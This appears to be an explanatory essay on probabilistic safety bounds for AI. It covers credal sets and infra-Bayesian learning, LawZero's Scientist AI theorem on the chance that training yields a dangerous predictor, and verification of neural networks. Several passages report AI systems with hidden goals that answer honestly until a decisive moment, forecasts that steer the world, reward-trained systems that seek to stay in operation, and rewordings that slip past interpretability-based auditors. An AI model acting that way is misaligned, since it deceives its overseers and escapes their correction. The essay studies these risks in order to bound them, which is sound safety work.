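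Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, consider realizability implausible for an AI in the open world. That world contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set of theories small enough to compute with can include a complete description of it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking realizability would also mean solving the original safety problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper that Bengio worked on, measures safety relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

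Bengio and colleagues hope to weaken the assumption with partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. A partial theory of the street would have to be right about cars and brakes but could ignore the rest of the world. They list this as an open problem and have no bound for it yet.

Kirschner and colleagues extend their method to families of theories that do not include the true one. This extension alone can't bound harm, because the theories may all be wrong about harm in the same direction. If none of the builders' theories allows for a camera that fails at night, even the one that predicts the most harm will underestimate the danger after dark.

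## What if no single probability distribution can be trusted?

The Bayesian bounds on harm require a prior for the true theory, but the builders of a delivery robot may have no good reason to choose one prior over another. Imprecise probability lets them keep every distribution they can't rule out. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the probability of some arguments can't be expressed as a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Peter Walley published a general theory of imprecise probability in 1991.

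The theory's central object is the credal set, a set of probability distributions used when nobody can justify choosing just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member assigns it, and its upper probability is the highest. When evidence arrives, each member updates in the ordinary Bayesian way. Unlike the theories in the Bayesian harm bounds, the members have no weights, so nobody can average their opinions or drop one that seems far-fetched. A harm bound that satisfies every member is therefore the upper probability of harm.

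*Imprecise Probability I* describes lower and upper probabilities as prices. A cautious dealer would pay no more than the lower probability for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and would sell one for no less than the upper probability. A Bayesian, like a logical inductor, buys and sells at the same price.

### A known 2 percent and an unknown one

Suppose the robot can use either of two streets. On the old street, long experience shows that a crossing has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident. On the new street, the builders know only that the chance is between 0.1 and 5 percent. If they had to give a single number, they might say 2 percent for both streets, even though the new one could be 20 times safer than the old one or two and a half times as dangerous.

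A Bayesian can express part of this difference, because a few new crossings would change the estimate for the new street much more than for the old one. But the Bayesian would still treat the next crossing as equally risky on either street, and many people don't choose that way. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single distribution fits both.

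A credal set does fit. The probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on blue is worth nothing in the worst case, while a bet on red is always worth 1/3. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 in the worst case, and "blue or yellow" is always worth 2/3. Under the rule of maxmin expected utility, a person picks the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that natural axioms about preferences imply this rule, as Kosoy and Pathak explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The robot following it takes the old street, because a worst case of 2 percent is better than one of 5 percent.

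Al-Najjar and Weinstein dispute this reading of Ellsberg's problem. They suggest that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having manipulated the odds, and a single distribution can represent that suspicion. Some experiments also suggest that the pattern of choices in Ellsberg's problem is rarer than most writers assume.

### Fifty steps

The difference between a known and an unknown risk becomes much larger when the robot repeats it. If each of 50 crossings causes an accident with probability p, whatever happened at the earlier ones, the chance of at least one accident is

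1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

With p at 2 percent, this is about 64 percent. It falls to about 5 percent with p at 0.1 percent and rises to about 92 percent with p at 5 percent. The new street's total can therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 92 percent. These limits are the same whether p has one fixed, unknown value or changes from crossing to crossing within the range.

The range widens further if the builders don't know how the crossings are related. The accidents might all have one cause, such as a faulty brake, and occur together or not at all. Or perhaps at most one can happen, because the operator withdraws the robot after the first.

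| What the builders know | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Each crossing has a 2% risk, independent of the others | 64% | 64% |
| Each crossing has a risk of 0.1% to 5%, whatever happened before | 5% | 92% |
| Each crossing taken alone has a risk of 0.1% to 5%, and nothing else | 0.1% | 100% |

The upper bound in the last row is vacuous, and the bound in the row above rules out very little and would exceed 99.99 percent after 200 crossings. Suppose the operator accepts a total risk of 10 percent. A robot whose true risk is 0.1 percent per crossing would meet that limit over 50 crossings, but a cautious guardrail would still forbid them. To get permission, the builders would have to show that the risk per crossing is at most about 0.2 percent. Evidence that it might be lower than 0.1 percent wouldn't help, because only the upper end of the range affects the bound.

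### Hypotheses that leave something open

So far, the range has been given in advance. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn with credal sets, in their 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is meant for environments too complex to be among the learner's hypotheses.

Such environments are hard to avoid in the open world, as Aryal and colleagues also argue. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the underlying limit is computational, because a learner can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the learner can perform. In Kosoy's words, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

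A wrong set of hypotheses can mislead a learner forever. Gelb imagines a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. After 31 tosses, a Bayesian who assumes the coin has a fixed bias, and starts by considering all biases equally likely, gives heads a probability of two thirds. The next 32 tosses are all tails. This learner expects the wrong side at the end of every run, and each mistake lasts twice as long as the last.

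A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner may not need to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate in general, but seeing the function's output for one fully connected network reveals which it is. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that no set of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can learn from will contain an exact description of the universe. That reply is convincing for an AI in the open world, but the objection does show that a hypothesis can be learnable even when it is very hard to compute.

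In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of a hypothesis that predicts the even-numbered bits in a stream and allows the odd-numbered ones to be anything. A Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, perhaps by treating them as fair coin tosses. If only a third of the odd bits are ones, the Bayesian's hypothesis is false, but the partial hypothesis is still true.

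Leaving something open also protects a learner from an opponent who can predict it. In Gelb's example, Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, so the bet seems to be worth 5 cents. But Omega foresees Bob's answers and chooses the question. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His average result is

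¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

Bob can't model Omega perfectly, because Omega's mind contains a model of Bob. Instead of trying to, Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. She declines the bet because it loses money in the worst case.

### What the learner can count on

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis as a rule that assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) over what the learner might observe. In each round the learner acts, and nature then picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows. Nature's choice may be adversarial and may depend on the whole history. In one of their examples, a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles are described fairly well by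 fixed probabilities, but people's behaviour requires a set of distributions, partly because people react to what the robot did earlier.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between a park path and a high street every day. Under the true hypothesis, it arrives on time with probability at least 80 percent through the park, and between 30 and 95 percent along the high street. The park has the better worst case, so a robot that knew the hypothesis could count on an average of at least 8,000 on-time deliveries in 10,000. Regret is the amount by which a learner's expected total falls short of that guaranteed 8,000. The robot may keep to the park even if the high street would have been 95 percent reliable, and the extra on-time deliveries it misses don't count as regret.

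The learner still needs a weaker form of realizability. At least one hypothesis must be true, meaning that its sets contain every distribution nature actually uses. Several can be true at once. "The park is at least 60 percent reliable" is also true here, and the learner's guarantee holds for the most favourable true hypothesis. Including "anything can happen" would ensure that at least one hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. The builders still need a hypothesis that is both true and informative. If all their informative hypotheses assume that nobody runs, a running child makes them all false.

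Appel and Kosoy proved that for several kinds of problem, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But their method can take far too long to compute. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented the first fast learning algorithm for one such class of problems, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the learner's choice to the average outcome. ARIA partly funded their work.

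The learner starts by guessing that each choice allows only a narrow range of average outcomes, which makes the choices look better than they are. It then repeats the choice with the best worst case. If the results depart clearly from the guess, it widens the guess and chooses again. Each widening at least doubles a measure of the guess's size, so the number of widenings grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. A first version waited a fixed number of rounds before checking and had regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to about √T by letting the learner stop early. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000, and no learner can do much better.

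Small changes to the problem can make it slow to solve. Kosoy and Pathak's learner requires the possible outcomes to fill a ball. If they instead form a simplex, the shape made by lists of probabilities such as those for "on time", "late" and "collision", the problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. Finding the best action is then hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. In other cases, planning is easy but learning is still hard.

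A regret bound also does not bound harm. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, a regret bound of 1,000 allows 1,000 rounds to go as badly as possible. The framework assumes that a bad round leaves later options intact so the learner can recover, which may be true of a late delivery but not of a fatal accident.

### Modelling people and combining models

Guaranteed-safe AI allows world models that return credal sets (sets of probability distributions), mainly because human behaviour is hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both accurate and readable, since an accurate one would itself be a generally intelligent AI. They propose that the world model list each person's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification for every combination of those behaviours.

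How much usefulness this sacrifices depends on what the list allows. A robot that travels and brakes like the one in the first example has to stay 3 metres away from people if they move at up to 2 metres per second. If the builders also allow for sprinters at 10 metres per second, the distance becomes 11 metres, and the robot could hardly use a busy pavement. A shorter list makes the robot more useful, but somebody then has to justify leaving the sprinters out.

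A large world model will also consist of many parts, and combining imprecise parts raises a problem that Liell-Cock and Staton try to solve in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024). Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide on which side to pass a pedestrian, who also steps to one side or the other. They collide if both choose the same side. Nobody has a probability for the pedestrian's choice. If the pedestrian can't see the result of the toss, the chance of a collision is exactly one half, because the coin matches either choice half the time, but if the pedestrian can react to the result, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

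In the most common mathematical treatment, the result depends on the order in which a program lists the two choices. It is one half if the pedestrian comes first and the whole range if the coin does. Liell-Cock and Staton give every unknown choice a name, so that two parts of a model can refer to the same choice or to different ones. The order then no longer matters, and they prove that their bounds are never wider than those of the earlier method. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) implements the idea as a working programming language, in which unknown choices need no special handling until the final calculation of probabilities. The narrower bound is correct only if the pedestrian can't react, which the modeller has to know from observing the street.

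### When learning doesn't help

Critics of imprecise probability point out that new information can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose a technician has one good sensor and one faulty one, labelled A and B, and tosses a fair coin to decide which to install in a robot. Nobody has any idea which label is on the faulty one. The chance that the robot has the faulty sensor is exactly one half. If somebody then looks and sees label A, the chance becomes the probability that A is faulty, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Seeing label B would widen the range just as much.

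The usual reply is that each committee member has updated correctly. A member who strongly suspects A should worry on seeing A and relax on seeing B, while another member should do the reverse. The committee's range is the same after either label, but its members' opinions depend on which label they see, so the range alone doesn't describe what the committee believes. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories.

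These replies defend the theory as an account of belief, but dilation can still cause trouble in a guardrail. A guardrail that permits a 60 percent risk of a faulty sensor would let the robot proceed before anyone read the label, but would block it afterwards whatever the label was. The builders can avoid this by judging the whole plan in advance. The plan "install the sensor and ignore the label" has a risk of one half under every distribution in the set, which is within the limit.

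Sometimes a range never narrows, however much evidence comes in. If the committee's probabilities that a camera is poor cover everything from 0 to 1, they will still do so after any number of successful tests, because some member always started out sure enough that the camera was poor to put the successes down to luck. Walley answered that total ignorance is a trivial state and that slightly stronger opinions are enough for learning. In the camera example, a poor camera misses somebody in one delivery in a hundred and a good one in one delivery in a thousand. If the prior probability that the camera is poor lies between 1 and 99 percent, 500 deliveries without a miss reduce the upper figure to about 52 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 1 percent. The range does narrow in this case, but the builders need a reason for starting at 99 percent rather than 99.99. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism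 and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the difficulty is quite general. Another remedy is to expel members who predicted the data very badly, much as some of the Bayesian bounds drop implausible theories.

### When the committee disagrees

If different actions are best under different distributions in a credal set, the set alone doesn't settle what to do. Defenders reply that this accurately describes someone who lacks the evidence to compare the options. That is reasonable as philosophy, but a robot in the middle of a crossing has to do something. Under the maxmin rule, it takes the action with the lowest upper probability of harm, even if that probability is above the usual limit.

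Adam Elga raised a harder problem in 2010, about decisions in sequence. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin about which nothing is known. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But someone who applies maxmin to each bet separately refuses both, since either could lose $10. Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities.

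Chandler disputes this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid refusing both bets. However, the rule Chandler favours has odd consequences in other problems. Judging the two bets together also works, as it did for the sensor, but it requires the AI to know which choices are coming. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, applied them to climate policy and came to largely negative conclusions, writing that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

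## Can one bound the chance that training yields a dangerous system?

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues at the non-profit LawZero and elsewhere published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives an upper bound on the probability that such a run produces a dangerous network. Suppose a network decides whether a delivery robot may cross a street. The earlier Bayesian bounds limit the chance that the next crossing causes an accident, while the new one limits the chance that training has produced a network that keeps approving crossings it should forbid.

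### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability of statements written in ordinary language. LawZero would train the predictor on much the same text as today's language models, but would first relabel most of it. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the society said so in 2025. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability as part of explaining why somebody made it. Users could then ask what is true as well as what people would say.

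Training reduces the predictor's loss, a measure of error that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior probability given the data. The data stay fixed during a training run, and the effects of the predictor's answers do not influence it. Developers also must not choose between two versions based on their results in use. Bengio gives the reason in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* A system that has learned from rewards keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares the predictor to gravity, which pulls an apple down regardless of who is underneath.

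Before each answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by a chosen factor or more.

A predictor counts as dangerous if all its answers together, once passed through the guardrail, would multiply the odds of harm by more than a second chosen factor, relative to never answering. Suppose this factor is ten. If the harm has a one in a million chance anyway, a predictor that raises this to 20 in a million is dangerous, but one that raises it to five in a million is not. If the harm already has a 10 percent chance, a predictor could raise it to about 53 percent without counting as dangerous. The definition therefore limits only what the predictor adds to the risk, so the total risk may still be high.

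### The theorem

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by loss, then uses two numbers to describe how common the dangerous ones are.

- R_shell describes the networks before training, when their weights are random. Some share of the random networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares.
- C_bad describes the effect of training. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous share within any band can become.

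Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall dangerous share is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell, however training spreads its results over the bands.

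Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one in a trillion random networks in any band is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous networks at most a thousand times more common. The chance that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion. If that factor could be as high as a trillion, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

The bands matter because training changes the loss enormously. Suppose only one random network in 10⁵⁰ predicts well, but training almost always produces one that does. Training then makes good predictors about 10⁵⁰ times more common, including the dangerous ones, even if it doesn't favour them over safe ones. Comparing networks within a band removes this effect.

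The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. This is a weak condition because a share can't exceed 100 percent, so a large enough number will nearly always work. The strength of the bound depends on how small the two factors are, and the paper argues that they are small but doesn't prove it.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The theorem is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a mental health chatbot whose guardrail has to prevent severe harm to 100 users. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly approves, and that 1 percent of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 of them would be

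0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this figure as an illustration and does not assume independence. On the same assumptions, a harm that needs only one such error would have a dangerous share of 1 percent, so the argument doesn't extend to single mistakes.

An appendix gives a geometric version, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The loss fixes the arrow's length. If ten of 1,000 questions matter for the harm and the arrow points in a random direction, those ten account on average for 1 percent of its squared length. If harm requires them to account for at least 10 percent, the appendix's formula implies that at most about 4 in 10³² directions are dangerous. With 100 questions, one of which matters, the same formula gives a bound of about one in 1,400. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on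 their errors being free to vary in very many directions.

A neural network's errors may be far less independent than that, because all its answers come from the same weights. Suppose one in a million predictors in some band generally fails to recognize slow emotional harm. That failure could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and R_shell would then be at least one in a million. The same problem arises when snow blinds a robot's camera and radar together. According to the appendix, its own estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share.

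The design partly protects against blind spots by requiring a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so a predictor that is wrong about many of those questions can't have a loss near zero. R_shell still uses the worst band, even if training hardly ever reaches it. The appendix's sharper bound weights each band by the chance that training ends there.

Before the paper came out, Bengio described the protection in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical random network produces nonsense, but R_shell also covers the extremely rare ones that predict as well as a trained network, and these would be highly capable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, about an earlier version of the proposal, considered drawing weights at random until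 a network had a low loss, and doubted that anyone would think this safer than ordinary training. The best reply is that LawZero's loss measures distance from the posterior, including on questions about harm, whereas a language model can have a low loss by imitating people, including their deception. That makes a low R_shell plausible for the lowest bands, but it doesn't give a numerical bound.

### Why training might not favour them

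If training rewarded results in the world, it would favour dangerous predictors whenever they got better results. LawZero's training has no such signal, but it could still favour them indirectly if something it does respond to, such as the steepness of the loss, happened to correlate with danger. According to the paper, any such effect should be small compared with the rarity of dangerous predictors. Its appendix suggests that the logarithm of C_bad should grow roughly with the number of coordinated errors. With ten errors and a constant of one, C_bad would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Multiplying this by 4 in 10³² still gives less than one in 10²⁷, but only if the errors are spread as evenly as the geometric picture assumes.

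The paper also turns "no stake in the outcome" into a mathematical condition on training. If two predictors differ only by a swap of possible futures that leaves the prior unchanged, training must treat them alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with the same symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 would need a matching pull towards −5. But it can hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore gives no protection against goals that the symmetry leaves unchanged, and the paper doesn't analyse how many harmful goals are like this.

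The paper also has a weaker result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and is then safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Like the theorems about logical inductors, this result gives no figure for any particular amount of training.

### Has anyone measured either factor?

Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad. The paper states that neither is "directly computable in practice". No full system exists to measure them on either, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

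Experiments could show that the factors are too large. The paper proposes training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none would be weak evidence unless the sample were very large. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a billion predictors in a band is dangerous, researchers would have to draw about three billion at random from that band without finding a dangerous one. Random weights almost never give a low loss, so researchers would need special sampling methods for the bands that matter most. They would also have to decide whether each predictor was dangerous, and the definition of danger uses the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate.

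Early prototypes may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for an early, rough system "probably the math doesn't apply". The paper rules out starting from an existing language model, but suggests that experiments that do so could still provide evidence about the design. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, including people with harmful goals, so the share of dangerous networks before LawZero's own training could be much higher than among random networks.

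### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden tendencies. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "not an absolute guarantee". The argument excludes honest mistakes that follow no pattern, the misuse of accurate predictions, and larger systems that use the predictor to take actions. The paper also sets aside attacks through specially written questions, manipulated data, and several predictors that influence one another.

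The theorem's most important omission is that it does not guarantee that the posterior reflects the hazard. It measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so if all the data come from daytime, a predictor can count as safe even though a robot's camera fails at night.

Even with an accurate posterior, the guardrail might allow answers that are harmful in combination, because it judges them one at a time and small effects can build up. If each of 1,000 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, together they multiply them by about 21,000. The paper therefore has to assume that the exact posterior, used with the guardrail, would be safe over the whole period of use. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as safe, which isn't always true.

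### Objections to the argument

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed technical reply to the theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written before the theorem's paper, predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. The theorem's paper answers several narrower objections.

One concern is that a system trained to predict well may learn to make the world more predictable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true by causing customers to withdraw their money. The paper argues that the training data are fixed during a run, so making a forecast come true can't lower the loss in that run. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. This is a good answer for a single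 run, but later runs may learn from data that earlier predictions have influenced. The paper allows such data only as ordinary records of what happened.

Critics also worry that training could produce a network that has its own goal and answers honestly until a decisive moment. The paper argues that whatever causes the errors, a predictor must make a coordinated set of them to do harm, and such sets are rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. This argument is convincing if the harm needs thousands of errors, but much weaker if a capable network could do the same harm with five, because five errors hardly change the loss and far more networks could make them by chance.

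A network's answers may also not reveal everything it has worked out internally. LawZero's design makes the predictor support its estimates with explicit statements, and training penalises statements that contradict each other. The paper concedes that knowledge the network can't express in words might remain hidden.

Finally, somebody may turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that no theorem about training can prevent this. Bengio intends to build such an agent himself, with safeguards, because companies want systems that act. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can cover this kind of agent, but the 2026 theorem does not.

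### Compared with a proof about an AI's goals

Although it uses probability, LawZero's 2026 theorem resembles the guarantee that Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted for Friendly AI, because its bound covers hidden aims and excludes honest mistakes. They, however, hoped for a proof about the internal structure of a particular program. The theorem requires no understanding of a network's internals, and its standard of safety depends only on the effects of a predictor's answers. A network with a harmful goal that never affected its answers would therefore count as safe.

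Bengio also avoids defining good goals mathematically. He told 80,000 Hours that a formula for harm is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. Developers would instead describe the harm in ordinary language, as with the earlier Bayesian bounds. He also said that his guarantee is not 100 percent.

A proof about a program's goals would apply to the specific program its builders intend to run, whereas LawZero's bound applies before anyone knows which network training will produce. A developer who has finished a run can't use the bound to tell whether the result is one of the rare dangerous networks. The risk also grows with the number of runs. With the invented bound of one in a billion, a million separately trained predictors would have up to a one in a thousand chance of including a dangerous one. The theorem also requires each run to start from fresh random weights.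 An AI that rewrites itself starts from the program it already has, so the theorem doesn't cover the series of rewrites that led Yudkowsky to look for proofs.

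## What bounds have been computed for real AI systems?

Researchers have calculated some bounds for existing AI systems, but nobody has measured the two factors in LawZero's theorem. The oldest method of calculating a bound is to run a system many times and count its failures.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

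(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

If a system fails at rate p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is about 5 percent when p × n is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would be less likely than that, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on a prior, so it need not be 95 percent.

This kind of bound takes little testing when the target is modest. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives one failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for the large-scale use of robots that handle objects. A robot could show that it meets this threshold by handling 30,000 items without a failure. For aircraft, the paper's threshold is one failure per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours without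 a failure, or about 340,000 years. A test fleet of a thousand aircraft would still need more than three centuries. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used arguments of this kind to show that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates for software before people start to rely on it.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people often assume. A car with a crash rate of one per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a crash, and a car with twice that rate has a 14 percent chance. A million miles without a crash gives a 95 percent upper bound of three crashes per million miles. Lowering that bound to one per million would take three million miles without a crash, and a single crash in that distance would raise it to about 1.6 per million.

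Bounds from testing apply only to the test conditions and the version of the system tested. Strictly speaking, testing must therefore start again after every software update. The bounds also assume that somebody notices every failure.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. The most common specification for neural networks is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for a given image and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel.

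Simple methods of proof can give loose bounds because they don't track how the parts of a network are related. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a verifier that records only the range of each copy can only bound it between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal pieces and handling each separately narrows the bounds to −0.1 and 0.1. But a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The best tools therefore also record how values depend on each other, and split the problem only where that helps.

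*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between these tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each problem involving that network, on a single rented machine. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

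The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, while the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026, settling only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

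Some results are bounds on a failure rate. One image classifier, trained to be easier to verify, correctly classified about 83.5 percent of 10,000 test pictures. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier is right on 66 percent of the pictures and stays right on them if every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. It ran out of time on another 6.6 percent. The classifier is therefore wrong, or can be made wrong by such changes, on between 27 and 34 percent of the pictures. For a similar network and changes four times as large, the proved share was only 35 percent. These figures apply only to the test pictures and to tiny changes in colour, so they don't cover a rotated picture or one with a sticker on it.

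Other problems in the competition concern physical safety more directly. One uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifiers can prove that a network gives acceptable advice throughout a range of flight situations. To conclude that the aircraft won't collide, one would also need a world model of how they fly and whether the pilots follow the advice.

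The safeNLP problems concern chatbots that should admit to being machines and shouldn't give harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The proofs show that this network correctly classifies every list within a certain box, chosen to contain a sentence and a number of its rewordings. They don't cover the language model itself or any rewording that it places outside the box.

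The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding also casts doubt on the proofs, because many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers, when it actually rounds them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

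### First certificates for language models

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for certifying that the model's next word stays the same when the numbers representing its input change slightly. The method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 2, it gave no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. However, at one setting, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of successful certificates from 54 percent to 40 percent.

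The language model's certificates are only as reliable as the experiments that justify the multiplier. Those experiments were small, with 450 checks on 150 different samples. If we count the samples as independent trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2 percent on the rate of false certificates.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined tools for reading a model's internal states. Such a tool is often a simpler network that imitates one layer of the model, with readable labels such as "pathogen" for its active parts. They proved upper bounds on how far the imitation can differ from the original when synonyms replace words in the input. In the early layers of GPT-2, the largest difference was about as big as the changes the synonyms caused in the model itself, and it grew in later layers.

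Special training reduced the bound for one layer by about 90 percent. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active labels that the label would stay in the top 20. An auditor who relied on the labels could therefore miss a dangerous request after a slight rewording. Each bound covers only one layer, for a region built around the internal states observed in that layer. This is because the verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

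### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs, whereas local robustness covers only the inputs near a given one. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to try every one. Doing so is a "brute-force" proof, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

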